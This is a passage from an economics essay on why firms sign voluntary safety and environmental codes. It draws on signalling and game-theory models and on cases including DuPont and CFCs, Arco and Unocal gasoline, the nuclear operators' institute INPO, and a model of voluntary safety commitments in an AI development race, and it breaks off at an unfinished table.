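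Four conditions must hold before firm 1 adopts early for this reason. First, firm 1 must gain from regulation even when its cost is high. If it gained only when the cost was low, it could announce that the cost was low and the government could believe it. Second, regulation must raise welfare when the cost is low and reduce it when the cost is high, since otherwise the government would not need the information. Third, the government must be pessimistic enough that it would not regulate without new evidence. Fourth, firm 1 must care enough about later profits to accept a loss now.

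The outcome depends on how much weight firm 1 gives to second-period profits. This weight can exceed 1, because the second, regulated period may last much longer than the first.

If the weight is small, firm 1 never adopts early, so the government learns nothing. In this pooling outcome, society can miss out on a worthwhile rule.

If the weight is moderate, firm 1 adopts early when the cost is low but not when it is high. The government can therefore infer the cost from the firm's choice (a separating outcome, as in Spence's model of degrees), and it regulates exactly when it should.

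If the weight is large, firm 1 is tempted to adopt early even when the cost is high. The government would be foolish to trust early adoption completely, so the result is a "semi-separating" outcome. Firm 1 always adopts when the cost is low and sometimes when it is high, and the government responds to adoption by regulating only some of the time. It therefore sometimes imposes a rule that lowers welfare. (A second, pooling outcome is also possible in this range, in which firm 1 never adopts and the government never regulates. Denicolò considers it less reasonable.)

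### The Cournot example

Denicolò illustrates the model with Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Demand is *p* = 1 − *X*, where *p* is the price and *X* is total output. The dirty technology costs nothing per unit. In the case of expensive compliance, the clean technology costs firm 1 one-eighth per unit and firm 2 three-eighths.

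| | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both use the dirty technology | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only firm 1 uses the clean technology | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.141 |
| The law requires both to use it | 0.500 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

Regulation raises firm 1's cost by 0.125 and the price by 0.167, which satisfies Salop and Scheffman's condition. Firm 1 earns more on each unit and also sells more. In this version of the model, firm 1 gains from regulation whenever its compliance-cost advantage over firm 2 (here 0.25) exceeds its own compliance cost (0.125).

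Firm 2 loses about 86% of its profit. Together the firms earn 0.222 without regulation and 0.156 with it, so an association representing both would have good reason to oppose the rule firm 1 wants.

If firm 1 adopts early, it bears the cost alone for one period and earns 0.0625 instead of 0.111, while its competitor temporarily earns more than before. Firm 1 thus loses 0.0486 in the first period and gains 0.0295 in each later period of regulation. Even if regulation is certain to follow, early adoption is worthwhile only if later profits together count for at least 1.65 times as much as first-period profits.

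In the favourable case, Denicolò supposes that the clean technology costs firm 1 nothing extra, so firm 1 adopts it early no matter how much weight it gives to the future. If that weight is below 1.65, only a firm with no extra cost adopts early, and the government can infer the firm's cost from its choice. Above 1.65, a firm with the higher cost is also willing to imitate this early adoption.

Some further invented numbers illustrate how much harm the imitation could do. Suppose each unit made with the dirty technology does damage of 0.2, the government initially sees a 20% chance that compliance is cheap, and later profits count three times as much as early ones. Welfare is 0.311 without regulation. Regulation raises it to 0.372 if compliance is cheap and lowers it to 0.281 if compliance is expensive, so the government wants to regulate only if it thinks the chance of cheap compliance is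 at least 33%. In the semi-separating outcome, firm 1 adopts early about half the time when compliance is expensive, and the government regulates after about 55% of early adoptions. Overall, there is a 22% chance that the government imposes a rule that lowers welfare, and a 9% chance that compliance is cheap and the government fails to regulate.

### Keeping a newcomer out

Firm 1 does not need a better technology if its competitor has yet to enter the market. In Denicolò's second example, firm 1 is a monopolist in the first period, and a potential entrant with the same production costs must pay a fixed cost of 0.1 to enter in the second. Without regulation, the entrant would earn 0.111 before paying this fixed cost, so it would enter. If the law required a clean technology that added 0.125 to the cost of each unit, the entrant would earn only 0.085 and would stay out.

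Firm 1 would rather be a monopolist with higher costs, earning 0.191, than share an unregulated market and earn 0.111. It will adopt the code early if it gives later profits at least 0.73 times the weight of early ones. If the true cost were 0.25 per unit, it would do so only if that weight were at least 3.71. At weights between these two, only the low-cost firm adopts, so the government can trust adoption as a signal of low costs over a wide range. The rule still leaves buyers facing a monopoly, but the government accepts this because it values the reduction in pollution more.

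This example is relevant to any young industry where established firms advocate demanding rules. Those firms may benefit even if the rules burden few of their current competitors, provided the rules deter new firms from starting up.

### Which facts would support this explanation

A firm that signs a code to impress consumers needs them to know about it, but a firm that wants to raise its competitors' costs through legislation only needs the government to notice. Denicolò therefore thinks his explanation applies better to production processes and to goods that only other businesses buy. A firm trying to raise its competitors' costs should also welcome a binding rule and may lobby for one, whereas a firm that adopted a code to head off regulation would prefer no rule.

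We would also expect less efficient firms to oppose the rule, dividing the industry. A signatory that resists making its code binding is probably not trying to raise competitors' costs, though supporting a law does not by itself prove that a signatory is trying to raise them.

Two cases fit the explanation better than most, but neither firm signed an industry code. The cases are therefore direct evidence about early adoption and support for regulation, not about codes.

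### Arco's gasoline

In the early 1990s the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, adopted rules for cleaner gasoline known as Phase II. Refiners expected the rules to raise costs substantially, and their trade association strongly opposed them. But Arco, the largest firm, supported them. It had developed a cleaner gasoline called EC-X during the 1980s, and it asked the regulator to consider EC-X as the basis for the standards that would apply from 1996. Denicolò, who relies on a case study by the economist Jennifer Brown, interprets the development of EC-X as a signal that a stricter standard would not be too expensive.

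Later price data are broadly consistent with this. Brown (2009), in *The Market Effects of Going Green*, compared wholesale gasoline prices in California with those in other regions. California prices rose when the large refiners had to comply, probably because their production costs were higher. The gap widened significantly once small refiners had to comply too. Brown thought this pattern and the industry's increasing concentration suggested that the rules may have hurt small refiners most and increased the profits and market share of large ones.

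Brown (2011) then looked at petrol stations and found that the large refiners that also sold directly to motorists had raised their retail prices by more than the rules raised their costs, and had gained market share. But retail prices rose less than wholesale prices, so the total gain was smaller than the earlier figures implied.

These results show which refiners benefited, but not whether they planned to. If large refiners as a group gained, some of the gain presumably went to members of the association that had fought the rules. They may have misjudged their own interests or expected costs that did not materialise. Arco could also have supported Phase II and offered its own gasoline because it feared another rule that would suit it less. Its request that the regulator use EC-X is the best evidence of a competitive motive, since a firm that merely accepted cleaner fuel had no need to propose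 its own formula.

### DuPont and CFCs

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and aerosols. After scientists linked CFCs to ozone depletion in 1974, the company promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it fought regulation for the next decade. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve production by 2000, and in March 1988 DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely.

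Maxwell and Briscoe give a commercial explanation. The loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too many factories, and real CFC prices had not risen for more than ten years. DuPont had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s but expected them to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could manage. A limit on CFCs would therefore replace a cheap, low-margin commodity with speciality products that earned higher margins.

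DuPont's spending is consistent with this account. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. It committed more than $45 million in 1989. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager who said years later that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

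Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which undermines observers' speculation that DuPont changed its mind because its patents were expiring. Smith also found that DuPont's management stayed much the same through the policy changes, so new leadership does not explain them either.

The company said it had followed the science. Two of its scientists began a review in June 1986 and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In March 1988 an international panel that included one of those scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and senior managers approved the phase-out within a week. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, but it proves little about the company's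 motives, because the company had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986.

DuPont's biggest rivals were also well placed to develop substitutes, which is a further difficulty for the rivals'-costs explanation. The British company ICI and the French company Atochem had the money to do so, and ICI was only months behind DuPont in producing one of the most important substitutes. Thirteen producers jointly tested the new chemicals for toxicity and environmental effects, although they competed fiercely over how to manufacture them. Small producers were the clear losers, particularly those in developing countries. These countries wanted access to the technology, but the treaty did not force the large companies to license it.

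DuPont may have been at least as interested in stopping its rivals from gaining an advantage. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of American restrictions on aerosols, while European producers carried on producing. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont supported the treaty on condition that American officials could ensure it gave the Europeans no advantage. The company also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable if industry did nothing, and an international rule would at least apply to its foreign competitors. A firm that wanted only the same limit for everyone would have behaved similarly.

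The strategy only partly succeeded. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new chemical, which eliminated the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. The disappointing profits do not disprove the motive, but they show how much a firm risks when it invites a government to regulate its market.

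### Innovating to invite regulation

In Denicolò's model, the firm already knows how to comply cheaply. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, asked whether the prospect of burdening competitors would lead a firm to develop the technology in the first place. In his model, everyone has the same information, but the regulator cannot commit to the standard it first announces. Firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on their results.

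A firm that does successful research can therefore bring a stricter standard on itself. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research, and the regulator achieves 83% of the possible gain in welfare. If the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, it would achieve 98%.

With two competing firms, the regulator achieves 99% without any commitment. Each firm knows that if it doesn't do the research, its rival may do it, obtain a stricter standard and gain a cost advantage. This competition prevents most of the damage from the ratchet effect.

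The motive weakens if competitors can copy the innovation. In the same example, research falls by half if 40% of each firm's technology leaks to its competitor, and stops at 80%. Grey (2018), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, reaches a related conclusion with a model in which a polluting firm invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules, because the rules take market share from a rival that has not invested.

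A bigger cost advantage does not always give a firm more reason to innovate. If its competitor is only moderately behind, the regulator in Puller's model relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, and extra research achieves little. If the competitor is much further behind, the leading firm does a great deal of research and obtains a standard that drives the competitor out. If the gap is wider still, the regulator decides not to regulate. Puller warns that these results depend heavily on his assumptions, but the US Department of Energy faced this dilemma when it set refrigerator standards in 1998. It worried that requiring all firms to match the leading firm's efficiency might raise antitrust concerns.

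Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger regulation. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool believed regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage". He was not neutral, but he was well placed to know which firms the regulations would burden.

Unocal, another oil company, went further than Arco. It first applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990 and told California's regulator the following June that refiners could change certain properties of gasoline fairly cheaply. In November 1991 the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's formulas. Unocal then amended a patent application to match the standards more closely and waited until January 1995 to announce that it would charge royalties. Courts ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed its patent.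 The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, alleged in 2003 that Unocal had concealed its intentions in order to obtain the standards.

Unocal could profit without being more efficient than its competitors, because complying with the law required them to use technology it owned. The royalties they paid raised their costs and were income for Unocal.

### Why a low-cost firm may keep quiet

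The ratchet effect also gives firms a reason to hide how cheaply they can comply. In the Cournot example, suppose firm 1's advantage over firm 2 were a sixteenth per unit instead of a quarter. Regulation would then cut firm 1's profit from 0.111 to 0.098. Although firm 1 would still be more efficient, it would prefer the government to think compliance was expensive, so adopting a code early would be a mistake.

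Puller cites claims that American car manufacturers delayed emission standards in the 1970s by deliberately innovating slowly. California postponed its requirements for zero-emission vehicles several times because few suitable cars were commercially feasible, and campaigners accused manufacturers of suppressing fuel cell technology. Slow progress alone does not prove these accusations, since difficult engineering could also explain it.

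The implication for voluntary codes is that some capable firms will avoid demanding targets. A firm that easily meets a strict code shows the regulator what it can afford, and may then face stricter rules or enforcement. Vague targets reveal less, so firms that sign a weak code may be able to meet a stricter one.

An efficient firm should reveal its low compliance costs only if the resulting regulation would give it an advantage over competitors large and lasting enough to outweigh its own added costs. Denicolò describes his conditions as restrictive and offers his model as a complement to other explanations. The model also includes only two firms, which makes the strategy look easier than it is. In an industry with several efficient firms, all of them gain from the regulation while the early adopter bears the cost of the signal, so each would rather let another go first.

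### Private advantage and public benefit

A rule can be good even if a firm would profit from it. Salop and Scheffman conclude that a strategy which raises costs and prices without raising demand must reduce welfare, but they count only profits and consumers' gains, not the harm to everyone else that safety and environmental rules are usually meant to prevent. In the example with pollution damage of 0.2, regulation raises welfare from 0.311 to 0.372 when compliance is cheap, even though firm 2 loses most of its profit.

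The Montreal Protocol is a good example. DuPont hoped to profit from the treaty, which, with its later revisions, also led countries to eliminate chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators look for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", because firms that expect to gain can break an industry's united opposition, as DuPont did when it changed its position in 1986.

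A government can accept such support and still be careful about the details. If it limits emissions, competitors are free to find a cheaper way of complying. If it requires a particular formula, they have less freedom and may have to pay the formula's owner. A regulator would therefore do well to ask about patents before adopting a method that one firm has proposed.

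## Codes as limits that competitors accept together

A firm may be willing to take more care but unwilling to do so alone, because careless competitors would take its customers. A shared limit can solve this problem, even in an industry of identical firms, if each firm has good reason to believe the others will keep to it.

### Two firms

Suppose two identical firms each choose whether to be careful or careless. If both are careful, accidents are rare, the public trusts the product and each firm earns 3. If both are careless, each earns 2. If only one is careless, it saves money and takes some of the other's customers, so it earns 4 and the careful firm earns 1.

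| A firm earns | If the other is careful | If the other is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By being careful | 3 | 1 |
| By being careless | 4 | 2 |

A firm earns 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does. Both firms are therefore careless and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the table, so each firm still has reason to break it. A firm that trusts its competitor's promise expects to earn 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own, and one that distrusts it expects 2 instead of 1.

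A penalty above 1 makes care the best choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that breaks its promise earns 2.5 against a careful competitor and 0.5 against a careless one, and care would earn it more in either case. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2. Neither firm breaks its promise, so neither pays the penalty, and both gain from having it apply to them. A firm that signs for this reason should want inspections and penalties that apply to itself, and a signatory that resists them probably has another reason for signing.

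Firms that compete year after year may not need a penalty. Each can be careful until the other first breaks the code, then be careless in every later period. A firm that breaks the code would then gain 1 now and lose 1 in each later period. If it gives each period's profit a weight of *w* relative to the period before, those losses are worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, which equals *w*/(1 − *w*). They outweigh the gain if *w* is more than 1/2, and equal it if *w* is 1/2.

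This result depends on quick discovery. If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the firm gains twice before it loses anything, and *w* must be at least 0.71. The weight also depends on the chance that competition will continue. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but sees only a 50% chance that the market will still be open to competition, has a weight of 0.45. Firms therefore find a shared limit hardest to keep when one of them may soon win the market.

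Patience makes it possible for both firms to be careful, but if each expects the other to be careless, both will be careless. A written code can help even without penalties, by setting out what each firm can expect of the other and what counts as a breach.

### A competitor that has not signed

A third firm that has not signed can change these payoffs. If it is careful, the two signatories earn what they did before. If it is careless, it takes business worth 1.5 from each careful signatory but none from a careless one, which can match its prices.

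Two careful signatories then earn only 1.5 each, less than the 2 they would each earn if both were careless. Each signatory also has more reason to break the code, because it can now earn 4 by being careless and only 1.5 by being careful. The penalty needed to keep it careful rises from 1 to 2.5, and enforcing the code with that penalty would leave the signatories worse off than having no code.

A release clause solves this problem for the signatories by letting them relax if the third firm is careless. They then earn 3 if it is careful and 2 if it is not, so they never do worse than they would without a code. Without the clause, they would have to stay careful regardless, and signing would be worthwhile only if they saw more than a one-in-three chance that the third firm would be careful, so the clause can persuade cautious firms to sign.

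It may also restrain the third firm. Suppose that firm earns 4 by being careless while the others are careful, 2 once they relax, and 3 if all three are careful. It then faces the same choice as a firm in the repeated game and may choose to be careful.

But some firms lose nothing when their competitors relax their standards. A newcomer with no reputation to protect may be happy to see everyone cut corners, and a release clause then allows the least careful firm in the industry to end the code for everyone.

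The clause can also undo the code if each signatory decides for itself when the conditions for release have been met. A firm that can avoid the penalty by declaring a competitor careless faces no real penalty, so it is back in the situation shown in the original table. Honest mistakes can also end the code. Suppose each of five signatories has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that a competitor has cut corners. The first to relax gives the other four a real reason to follow, so the code has a 59% chance of surviving any given year and lasts about two and a half years on average. An outside body that rules on breaches would make such mistakes less likely, and a duty to return to the limit when the competitor does would make them less damaging.

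Some AI developers' safety policies include release clauses, which let a firm relax its commitments if a competitor doesn't observe similar ones. These clauses are useful evidence of motive. A firm that signs a code to advertise its quality has little reason to want one, because careless competitors make the firm stand out more. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs would rather compel them to comply. A release clause fits a firm that wants a shared limit, but it also suits one that wants an excuse to leave. How a firm invokes the clause should show which it wanted. A firm that wanted the limit has reason to name the competitor and the breach, relax its commitments no further than it must, and offer to return to them.

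### Why firms may fail to agree

Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, argued that self-regulation had never lived up to its promise because its benefits are usually public goods, which every firm enjoys whether or not it has contributed to them. He found it ironic that society relies on the market to discipline business, yet where the market fails, competition makes it harder for firms to discipline themselves.

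Maitland thought the problem was especially bad in the United States, where business was extremely fragmented and the country had put up barriers to collective action by firms. In other societies, a "peak organisation" representing business as a whole had administered collective action and provided an alternative to more government control.

Free riding does not always destroy a code. In the earlier example of ten firms, a precaution costs a firm 2 and brings every firm in the industry a benefit of 1. If three firms take it, each gains 3 and pays 2. If each believes that the other two would stop if it left, none will leave, because it would lose its net gain of 1. The other seven firms gain 3 each without paying. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports evidence of such a group in the American chemical industry, where enough firms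 kept a programme going even though each would have gained by free riding.

Punishing those who break the rules is harder. Lenox describes how some New England lobster fishermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished, and how Maghribi traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. A modern company can't lawfully destroy a competitor's property, and its trade association can punish members only as far as they value membership. In the two-firm example, membership would have to be worth more than 1 to each firm.

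### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies made it very expensive to leave their voluntary code. In 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards beyond the legal minimum and check that every plant met them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gave the first in-depth account of the change that followed. The companies were hostages of each other because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

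The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. Teams of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, inspected each site every two years, and INPO graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives privately and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at that meeting.

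Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to seek good grades. They insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, which charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. The insurer also required them to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO also had the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), behind it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged extra inspections, but the plant's owner did not respond adequately. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their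 jobs. The case established INPO's authority, but it suggests that pressure from other companies would not have been enough without the regulator's power to close the plant.

Weak competition probably also helped. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories, so a careless operator could not take a careful one's customers. If this reduced the gain from carelessness in the two-firm example from 1 to 0.2, a firm would need to give next period's profit a weight of only 1/6, instead of 1/2, to remain careful.

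The scheme has survived even though some utilities now compete with each other, so competition may threaten an established scheme less than a new one. According to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member. INPO can still suspend a member that refuses to deal with serious problems, and it ensures that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that INPO discovers.

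Nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the National Commission gave INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and no comparable plants operated without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

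The members' conduct fits a code meant as a shared limit better than one meant to burden rivals. Members lend each other staff and share what they learn from equipment failures, which makes compliance cheaper for all of them.

The National Commission doubted that the oil industry could simply copy the scheme. Oil companies were more varied and fragmented, used different technology at different sites, and feared that inspections would reveal secrets to competitors. Their main standard-setting body, the American Petroleum Institute, was also their chief lobbyist. One industry representative said that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost all operators could readily meet. Any limit that needs general agreement carries this risk, because even the least willing firm has to accept it.

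### A model of voluntary agreements in a race

Utilities could not realistically refuse to join INPO. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a race to ask whether a voluntary agreement would still work if firms could refuse to join.

In the model, two teams compete to finish a technology that takes 100 rounds of safe work. In each round, a team works either safely, which costs it 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and makes it 1.5 times as fast. The teams share an income of 4 per round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A team that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

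The table shows what one team earns per round, on average, at four levels of disaster risk, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe team | Safe against an unsafe team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 51 | 23 | 46 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 20%, both teams do better by taking risks. At 60%, the payoffs rank in the same order as the 3, 2, 4 and 1 in the two-firm example, so each team takes risks although both would prefer to be safe. At 70%, a team that knows its competitor will be safe also prefers to be safe, but being safe alone would leave it so much worse off that it may take risks as a precaution. A promise alone might then be enough, because neither team would gain by breaking it. At 90%, Han and colleagues expect teams to choose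 safety without any agreement. According to them, unsafe conduct tends to spread when the risk is between roughly 33% and 78%, although safety would be better for both teams.

Before the race, each team can offer to commit itself to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and committing has a small cost in every round. Teams follow one of five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it;
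- commit and keep the promise, but leave the punishing to others;
- commit and break the promise;
- refuse to commit and take risks;
- refuse to commit but work safely anyway.

Teams that follow either of the first two strategies take risks if their partner refuses to commit, so their commitment binds them only if their partner also commits. Punishment slows the offender down. A competitor that imposes it also loses some speed, but an outside institution can punish the offender without slowing honest teams.

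Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy more successful players and occasionally tried something new. When the risk was low, most refused to commit and took risks. At the lower end of the range of risk where firms need an agreement, teams that committed and punished offenders became the most common. At higher risks, most teams acted safely without committing, which spared them the burden of an agreement.

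They compared these results with unconditional sanctions, which punish all unsafe conduct, whether or not the team had promised to be safe. When punishing slowed the punisher little and the offender a lot, unconditional sanctions also discouraged risk-taking where it was better for both teams. The voluntary scheme avoided this because it exempted teams that refused to commit. When punishing slowed both teams equally, unconditional sanctions left much unsafe conduct in the range where safety was better, and the voluntary scheme reduced it. A team that refused to commit gained little, since its partner took risks too. Sanctions by an institution produced a similar pattern, but weaker ones prevented less unsafe conduct.

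The case for letting firms refuse depends heavily on how the model counts harm. A team that causes a disaster loses its earnings, but the model includes no harm to the public, so a disaster risk of up to a third counts as worth taking. If each disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize was worth, that threshold would fall to a sixth, and exempting firms that refuse to commit would look much less attractive.

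The model also assumes that a team can see whether its partner kept the promise. Each agreement involves only two teams, so one refusal cancels it and nobody has to stay safe while an outsider races ahead. Han and colleagues expect the same general results with more teams but leave agreements among larger groups to future work. A real industry may also consist of a few firms that plan ahead rather than a hundred that imitate each other. The results support making a commitment conditional and enforcing it, but they don't show how much risk a regulator should allow.

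### Competition law

The model lets one team slow another down for breaking an agreement. Real competitors who tried this could find themselves in court.

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, generally regardless of the firms' intentions. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements, including most technical standards. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as limits on production or technical development, but it exempts some if consumers share the benefits and fewer restrictions could not achieve them. Competitors that agree to delay a risky product may therefore have to defend the delay even if safety was their only aim.

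Regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. A Department of Justice speech on self-regulation quoted Adam Smith's remark that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. In 1969 the department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. Official attitudes have softened since then. Debra Valentine, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, described a century of American policy as moving from "instinctive aggression to watchful encouragement".

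Antitrust law also limits how an association can punish its members. Lenox notes that firms may not collectively boycott a competitor and that fines are likely to worry antitrust authorities. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, calls direct sanctions the foremost requirement of an effective code but warns that they may be unlawful. Effective programmes avoid this problem by relying on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Some exclusions are easier to defend. Pitofsky points out in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that professional associations often exclude unqualified applicants to assure the public of a minimum level of competence.

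Competitors cannot justify a restriction in court merely by claiming that it protects the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

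### Telling a safety limit from a price-raising one

The two-firm table could also describe a price cartel. If "careful" means "charges a high price", both firms earn 3 by keeping prices up, and either can earn 4 by undercutting the other. Cartel members also want to monitor and punish each other, so neither higher profits nor strict enforcement shows that a limit is about safety. The important difference is the source of the extra profit. Profit from fewer accidents may also benefit customers and bystanders, while profit from higher prices comes at customers' expense.

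Some limits restrict supply as a cartel would and also conserve a shared resource. The Tuck article describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who agreed to catch fewer lobsters and increased their profits. A cartel would want a smaller catch, but a smaller catch also leaves more lobsters to breed, which makes future catches easier. One way to judge such a limit is to check whether it changes with the number of lobsters or with their price. A conservation limit should loosen when the stock recovers, even if the larger catch lowers the price.

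A safety code is easier to defend if it restricts a dangerous practice and leaves firms free to decide how much to sell and at what price. It should let newcomers join on the same terms and allow any method of compliance that works. Firms should exchange only the information needed for safety. INPO's members share information about equipment failures but not power market data, and INPO expects them not to use its information to gain a competitive advantage.

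An agreement to withhold a product until it passes a published safety test is easier to defend than an agreement to withhold it for a year. Firms still compete under the safety test agreement, because a firm that makes its product safe sooner can sell it sooner.

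## Other reasons for adopting a code

A firm may sign a code for reasons other than impressing customers or holding back competitors. It may want to prevent a new law, improve relations with its regulator or repair the damage from another firm's accident, or its managers may think the code's rules are right. Firms that sign the same code for different reasons behave differently later.

### Forestalling a law

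Firms often write codes while legislators are considering stricter rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled how a code can stop a campaign for a law before it starts, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. In their model, firms first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms compete under whatever rules result. Because campaigning is costly, citizens will put up with somewhat more pollution than a law would allow.

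Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms have already adopted a code worth 7, a campaign might end in a law worth 11 in total. The campaign would then add only 4, which is what it costs, so citizens would have no reason to start it.

The code therefore has to be stricter when campaigning is cheaper. If campaigning cost 10 or more, citizens would never start, and the firms would not need a code. If it cost almost nothing, the code would have to be nearly as strict as the law, and the firms might prefer to risk legislation. Firms can also prevent a law in more situations if they act together, because each firm acting alone would rather leave the expense to the others.

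Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was unregulated in the United States. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, which suggests that firms did more where citizens could organise more easily. But 1987 was the first year for which firms had to report their releases. Share prices fell on the day the figures came out, so some firms may have been responding to investors.

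In 1991, the EPA asked firms to cut their releases of 17 chemicals voluntarily. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% in three years, compared with 22% for other reported chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues thought the programme might have signalled a greater threat of federal regulation. However, Innes and Sam (2008) cite later research arguing that the programme's effect disappears after allowing for changes over time.

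### When the public gains

Maxwell and colleagues concluded that citizens and firms both gain when a code forestalls a law, provided that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. In the example, citizens end up with 7 instead of 6, but only because they did not have to campaign. The code protects them less than the law would have (7 instead of 10). People who would never have joined the campaign, such as foreigners or future residents, get only the weaker protection and would be better off with the law.

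The model also assumes that firms cannot reverse their voluntary measures, perhaps because they have built the measures into a factory. Most published codes are easier to abandon. Lyon's article in *Regulation* argues that this is unlikely to harm the public, because activists save their resources and can campaign later if the code disappoints them. This is less reassuring if a firm can wait until public interest has faded before abandoning its code, since activists must then spend resources organising again.

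A firm that signs a code to forestall a law should do about as much as the threat requires. We would expect its code to address the same issues as the law, and its effort to decline once the threat has passed. It should also resist having the code made compulsory, whereas Denicolò's early adopter hopes to prompt regulation.

Disagreement within an industry is another clue to firms' motives. Lyon doubted that American firms' climate pledges in the early 2000s were meant to forestall a law, because the energy-intensive industries were split between firms that wanted serious action and firms that vehemently opposed it. He also noted that the government had promised credit for early emission cuts if it later imposed mandatory limits. The credits would be worthless without a law, so firms that had earned them had a reason to support legislation.

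Some voluntary programmes begin after the threat of a law has receded. In 1993 the Clinton administration abandoned its proposed energy tax after political resistance and turned to voluntary programmes and subsidies. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that such programmes may be weak tools that governments use when they cannot pass a tax. Firms that joined may have wanted the free technical advice and good publicity.

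### Bargaining under the threat of a law

A regulator can also use the threat of a law when negotiating with firms. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both. How much the firm concedes depends on how likely a law is if the talks fail.

Suppose cutting pollution by *q* units costs a firm *q*² and is worth 20*q* to the public. The best law would require a cut of 10 units, which would cost the firm 100. If there is a 50% chance of that law, the firm expects to lose 50 without an agreement, so it will accept any cut that costs it less than 50. The law's net benefit would also be 100, so the regulator compares each offer with an expected net benefit of 50.

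| Chance of a law if talks fail | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the firm accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
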